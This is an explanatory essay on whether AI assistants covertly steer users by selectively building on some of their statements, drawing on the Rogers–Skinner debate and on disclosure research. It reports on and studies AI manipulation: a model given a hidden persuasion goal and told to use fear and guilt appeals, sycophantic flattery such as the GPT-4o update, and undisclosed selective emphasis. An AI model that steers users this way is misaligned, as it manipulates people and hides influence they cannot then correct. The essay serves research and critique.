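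The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving people toward one option. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, the model used these techniques in 30% of its replies in that version and 9% in the other, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views or actions. Across all three topics, the version with more manipulation was only sometimes more effective, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor substitute for measuring changes in people's views and actions.

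This study shows that a model can influence people when instructed to, but not whether an ordinary assistant does so without being told to. Its list of eight manipulative techniques does not include building on one half of what a person says and ignoring the other. The researchers took their final measurements right after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted.

### The smallest study that would work

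A study to detect hidden selective reinforcement in a deployed assistant has to show that the assistant is selective, that its selectivity changes users, and that users don't notice. It could start by auditing real conversations on the consumer site with people who are weighing a real decision. If selectivity again has a standard deviation of 0.4 between conversations, about 126 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting an average selectivity of 0.10. If the audit finds no selectivity, there is little reason to test the other two claims, at least for the reply features it covered.

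Outside researchers can't change the assistant's training, but they could place a program between it and the participants. For each message, the program would request four replies. It would then treat three groups differently:

- The first group sees one of the four replies at random, which preserves the assistant's usual selectivity.
- The second group sees whichever reply best keeps the treatment of plans and doubts equal. Each person is paired with someone in the first group and gets about as much affirmation in total.
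- The third group gets the same even-handed replies as the second, but first reads a summary of the reasons that the assistant gave a partner in the first group.

The third group is needed because an elaborated plan contains information. If the first group differs from the second but not from the third, the assistant's reasons probably persuaded people. If the first group differs from both, giving those reasons in response to plans also mattered.

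All participants would rate both options before the conversation and receive even-handed replies at its beginning and end. A week later, they would answer a seemingly unrelated questionnaire that included the same decision. The researchers would wait until after this questionnaire to ask whether the assistant had favored one side, starting with open questions and ending with specific ones, because Levin showed how much a short interview can miss.

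Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study found effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups normally requires about 390 people in each. If people's first and last ratings correlate at .7, adjusting for the first ratings reduces this to about 200 per group, so a study with three groups would need about 600 people to complete the final questionnaire. Changes in what people say during the conversation may well be larger and need fewer participants to detect. But if the assistant is only slightly selective, its effect on decisions could be far smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, and a study of this size would probably miss it.

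## Can anyone only follow, and what should an assistant disclose?

A study like that could show that an assistant steers its users, but not whether any listener can avoid steering. Rogers and Skinner debated this on September 4, 1956, at the American Psychological Association's annual meeting in Chicago. Dooley explains in *Kuhn and Psychology* that both men accepted that psychologists could control people, but disagreed about whether they should.

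Skinner observed that people condemn coercion and compulsion but accept inducement and persuasion, though he considered all four to be control. He thought people tolerated the last two because they are weaker or harder to notice, and so preserve the illusion of choice. Since "all men control and are controlled," he wanted scientists to study control openly and design it well. On this view, a therapist who steps back does not free the client from control. If the counselor stopped influencing the woman with the bakery plan, her brother's failure and the oven in the empty shop would still influence her.

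Rogers agreed that, from a scientific standpoint, behavior has causes. But he argued that someone has to choose a purpose before science can serve it. Engineers can use science to work out the best way to build a bridge, but not to decide whether they should want one. Rogers also said that, in his experience as a therapist, clients became submissive and rigid when therapists controlled them, and free and creative when therapists refused to.

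Rogers's point about purposes still holds, because even if all listeners influence people, someone must decide what the influence is for. His evidence from therapy is weaker because it depends on therapists like him having refused control, and Murray and later Truax found that he responded more favorably to some kinds of statement than to others. Those selective responses may have partly caused his clients' growing independence.

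Dooley concludes that the two men talked past each other because each judged the evidence by his own standards. Rogers counted clients' experience of choosing as a fact about them, while Skinner looked for an outside cause whenever someone reported it. Rogers later recalled that Skinner's draft for the debate had mentioned people making choices. After Rogers seized on this, Skinner removed the word or put it in quotation marks.

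### Whose duck was it?

The two men met again in 1962, in a discussion transcribed in Integral Life's *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (1976). Skinner told a story in which Rogers went duck hunting, and he and a stranger shot at the same duck and reached it together. Rogers said, "You feel that this is your duck," and took it home. Rogers replied that the story was mostly true, but that he and the stranger had flipped a coin for the duck.

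Skinner used "control" to mean anything that helps determine what a person does, even if it is open and often fails. Rogers preferred to call this "influence." Under this broad definition, nobody can only follow, because a nod, a question or a silence can affect what someone says next.

Rogers also had aims for other people, though they were unusual for someone with influence. He wanted parents, teachers and therapists to create conditions that would make people more creative and self-directed, and harder for anyone to control. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 11*, Skinner responds to Rogers's call for therapy that offers help instead of control. He argues that nobody can help a person without exerting some control.

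### A myth or an attitude?

Client-centered therapists have continued the argument among themselves. In 1996, Maria Bowen called nondirectiveness a myth in the title of a chapter about one of Rogers's cases. Kahn (1999), in *A critique of nondirectivity in the person-centered approach*, argued that no therapist can be consistently nondirective, because all have personal and theoretical biases. Several colleagues published replies in 2002. Wilkins, in *Principle non directivity underpins person centred therapy*, thinks most of the controversy is about what "nondirectivity" means.

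Many defenders of nondirective therapy do not claim to lack influence. *What it really means to be non directive*, an article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, quotes two of them, Moon and Rice, who write that a nondirective attitude "does not imply that one has a belief of lacking influence." The client sets the goals of therapy, and the therapist's own goals are to listen, be present and be genuine.

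In practice, Brodley says, this attitude means that a therapist should normally answer a client's questions, because deciding that a question is a way of avoiding something would direct the client. A therapist who declines to answer should give a personal reason, such as not knowing the answer. The therapist may use techniques from other therapies, but only if the client asks for them or expresses a need they might meet. Even if researchers discovered the most therapeutic way for clients to talk, Brodley says, the therapist should not lead clients toward it.

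Brodley also says that this restraint makes clients feel freer and more powerful, an effect the therapist presumably welcomes. Kahn's argument is therefore compatible with Brodley's position and refutes only the stronger claim that a nondirective therapist has no influence or treats everything the client says in exactly the same way. But the therapist's attitude gives the client limited protection. Two equally sincere therapists could still differ in which statements they take up, and one who is sure of being nondirective has little reason to check the recordings.

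### Three things "I only follow" could mean

A company might say that its assistant only follows the user's lead. This could be a claim about the assistant's effects, its aims or its even-handedness, and each claim would need different evidence.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no effect on what users say or think | People randomly assigned to it differ afterward from people assigned to something else | Users change during conversations |
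| It has no aim of its own | Its instructions or training rewards favor an outcome, or it keeps pushing toward one outcome from different starting points | Its replies are uneven |
| It treats the user's ideas evenly | An audit finds that it takes up some kinds of statement more often than others | It praises users often |

It is hardly credible that an assistant people find useful has no effect on them. The claim also needs a comparison, since an assistant might change a user's mind more than a blank notebook would but less than a friend would.

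Researchers could test for an aim by having the woman drop the subject of the bakery or say that she has decided to keep her job. If the assistant keeps bringing her back to the bakery, it is behaving as if it had an aim. Uneven replies alone don't show this, since ELIZA had no aim and could still ignore her savings because of a comma. An assistant with no suspicious instructions could still have an aim, because training might have given it one.

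Anyone who claims that an assistant treats things evenly should specify which things. One reliable difference in treatment refutes a general claim of evenness, but an audit that finds no difference supports the claim only for the kinds of statement and reply it covered.

An assistant can also satisfy one claim and fail another. The simulated chatbot that Chandra and colleagues studied supported true and false claims equally but made some users nearly certain of a falsehood. The career reflection agent spread its praise fairly evenly, but its script required people to make decisions.

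### Is it wrong to select?

Treating ideas evenly can be harmful. Suppose a man tells an assistant that his neighbors are sending him messages through the radiator, and then says he might be imagining it. An assistant that encourages both ideas equally has a selectivity of zero and may still make him worse. A good listener would support the doubt more. Rogers acknowledged a similar difficulty in 1951. He advised new therapists to trust that clients have the resources to cope with their lives, but said this was hardest with clients who were harming themselves.

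Some ideas also deserve more attention because they are better. If the woman's sales forecast contains an arithmetic mistake, giving the mistake and the correction equal attention would not help her. Truax thought selective empathy might be partly why Rogers's therapy worked.

The case against selection is strongest when the listener hides it. If a counselor tells the woman, "I think you should open the shop," she can ask why, disagree or find another counselor. If the counselor just keeps bringing the conversation back to the shop, she may think her growing enthusiasm is entirely her own. She can't object to a preference she doesn't know about, or correct the counselor if it is mistaken.

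Rogers made much the same objection in 1962 to *Walden Two*, Skinner's novel about a planned community. The residents attend devotional exercises that feel sincere to them, but only the founder knows he designed them to keep people loyal to the community's code. Rogers thought residents who found out would at least stop going. Skinner answered that he had meant the description to sound cynical so readers would be critical. That answer doesn't settle whether the founder should have told the residents.

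A listener who claims only to follow also avoids having to justify any influence. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, Skinner says that people seldom ask what right therapists have to control others. One reason he gives is that some therapists, like Rogers, "insist that they are not exercising control at all." An assistant that made the same claim could avoid the question too, and its preferences would reach far more people than any one counselor's.

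Selection seems easiest to justify when it corrects a factual error or protects someone from serious harm. It is much harder to justify when the choice depends on the user's values, as when they are deciding whether independence is worth a lower income. It is usually better for an assistant to disclose even justified selection, though it may need to do so tactfully if the user is frightened or delusional.

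### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version told models not to flatter users or change position just to agree with them. It also barred models from pursuing their own agendas by steering users, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. Models were to take an objective point of view by default. If users showed signs of delusion or mania, models were to acknowledge the users' feelings without reinforcing false ideas.

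In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, describing the values and behavior it wants from the model. Anthropic ruled out flattery, sycophancy, manipulation, and creating false impressions through selective framing. Claude may still choose what to emphasize to be kind, as long as it does not mislead. On contested political questions, Claude should normally offer balanced information and not volunteer its opinions. Anthropic also wrote that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

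These rules would clearly forbid an assistant from hiding the case against opening a bakery to get someone to open one. They deal less well with selectivity that nobody intended. An assistant that learned from raters to develop users' plans more often than their doubts may have no agenda, and it can't feel uncomfortable about disclosing an influence it hasn't detected. Brodley's focus on the therapist's intentions has the same weakness. To catch accidental selection, a company would need a rule about results, such as a limit on how differently an assistant may treat plans and doubts of equal merit.

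Written rules also don't guarantee behavior. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### Does telling people weaken the influence?

In 1962 Rogers told a story, which he admitted might not be true, about students who smiled and nodded whenever their instructor made a certain gesture. The instructor made the gesture more and more often until the students told him what they were doing. Rogers argued that the smiles would then stop working, because the instructor would no longer see them as appreciation. He was dissatisfied with a theory of influence that works best when concealed. He said clients in his own therapy took part more intelligently when they knew its principles.

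Skinner replied that Rogers had blended two real events. In one, Skinner nodded at a psychiatrist across a table whenever the man's left hand came down, and within five minutes the man was making chopping motions. Skinner heard about the other from students, who said they had used their attention to get a hostile professor to lecture facing the blackboard. As far as he knew, neither victim ever found out, so neither case tests the effect of disclosure.

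Skinner thought that knowing about a reward destroys its effect only if the knowledge makes the reward worth less. Employees know that their wages influence them and still go to work, but an insincere compliment loses its value, like money after severe inflation. If he was right, disclosure would weaken an assistant's praise more than its arguments, because people value praise less once they learn it is automatic, but disclosure doesn't make a good reason any worse.

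Experiments on other kinds of influence suggest that disclosure often does little:

- George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, told people that a hypothetical form about end-of-life care had an answer already selected. The preselected answers still influenced their choices, whether they heard about this before or after filling in the form.
- Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. When advisers who earned more for high estimates had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.
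- Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI tool that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The writers' attitudes moved toward the tool's position, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

The writing experiment most resembles an assistant that builds on a user's ideas, although the tool favored a fixed position rather than whatever the user leaned toward. None of these experiments tested a warning about a particular reply, such as "I skipped what you said about your savings." Disclosure can also strengthen an effect. When Weinstein and Lawson told people that plural nouns earned the signal, those people said far more plural nouns. They had no reason to resist, and a user who trusts an assistant's judgment or wants to please it may not have one either.

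Disclosure still serves a purpose when it has only a weak effect on behavior, because people can choose to accept an influence only if they know about it. But a company can't treat a general warning as proof that its users are protected.

### Four remedies

Suppose the woman writes that she has found a good corner for the bakery but her savings may not last the winter. An assistant could try to avoid hidden selection in several ways.

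| Remedy | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| State the direction | "I'm going to focus on how the shop could work." |
| Offer the passed-over alternative | "We've discussed the corner, but not whether your savings would last." |
| Ask before elaborating | "Would you like to start with the shop or the money?" |
| Let the user set the stance | "You asked me to look for problems, so I'll start with the winter." |

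Stating the direction gives her something to disagree with. Rogers gave a similar example of a worn-out mother who tells her child to go to bed early because the child needs more sleep. He thought she should admit that she is too tired to put up with the child. The child would still be unhappy, but about the real reason. An assistant can state its direction only if it knows what it is, so this remedy suits written instructions better than habits learned in training.

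An assistant can offer the alternative it passed over even if it doesn't know why it did so, because the omission is visible in the conversation. But one sentence about savings after five paragraphs about the shop may not restore the balance. Mentioning every omission would also become tiresome, so the assistant might do this only before a major decision or after neglecting the same subject several times.

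Asking first leaves more of the choice to the user, though questions can lead people too. Skinner cited Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates claims to draw a geometrical proof out of an enslaved boy just by questioning him. Skinner copied out the boy's answers and found that the boy did little except agree. Nobody checked whether the boy could repeat the proof, and Skinner doubted that he could. Asking about both the shop and the money is fairer than asking "What excites you about the shop?", but it still leaves out her brother.

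Letting users set the stance makes the direction explicit and gives them control over it. However, many may choose affirmation, as many participants did when Ibrahim and colleagues let them try three versions of an assistant. Users could also forget a choice that still shapes replies months later, so the assistant should occasionally remind them of it.

Disclosure should be specific enough for the user to act on. If the assistant says only "I may be biased toward encouragement," the woman can't tell how much to discount five encouraging facts about her shop, because that depends on how many facts the assistant looked through to find them. Telling her that number and the discouraging facts would be more useful.

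The same applies to the conversation as a whole. An assistant should not claim that it only follows. It could instead tell her that it developed 16 of her 20 plans and 6 of her 20 doubts, and list the doubts it left out. A separate program should count these, since assistants can describe their own behavior wrongly. She could then check the list against the conversation and decide which doubts she wants to discuss.
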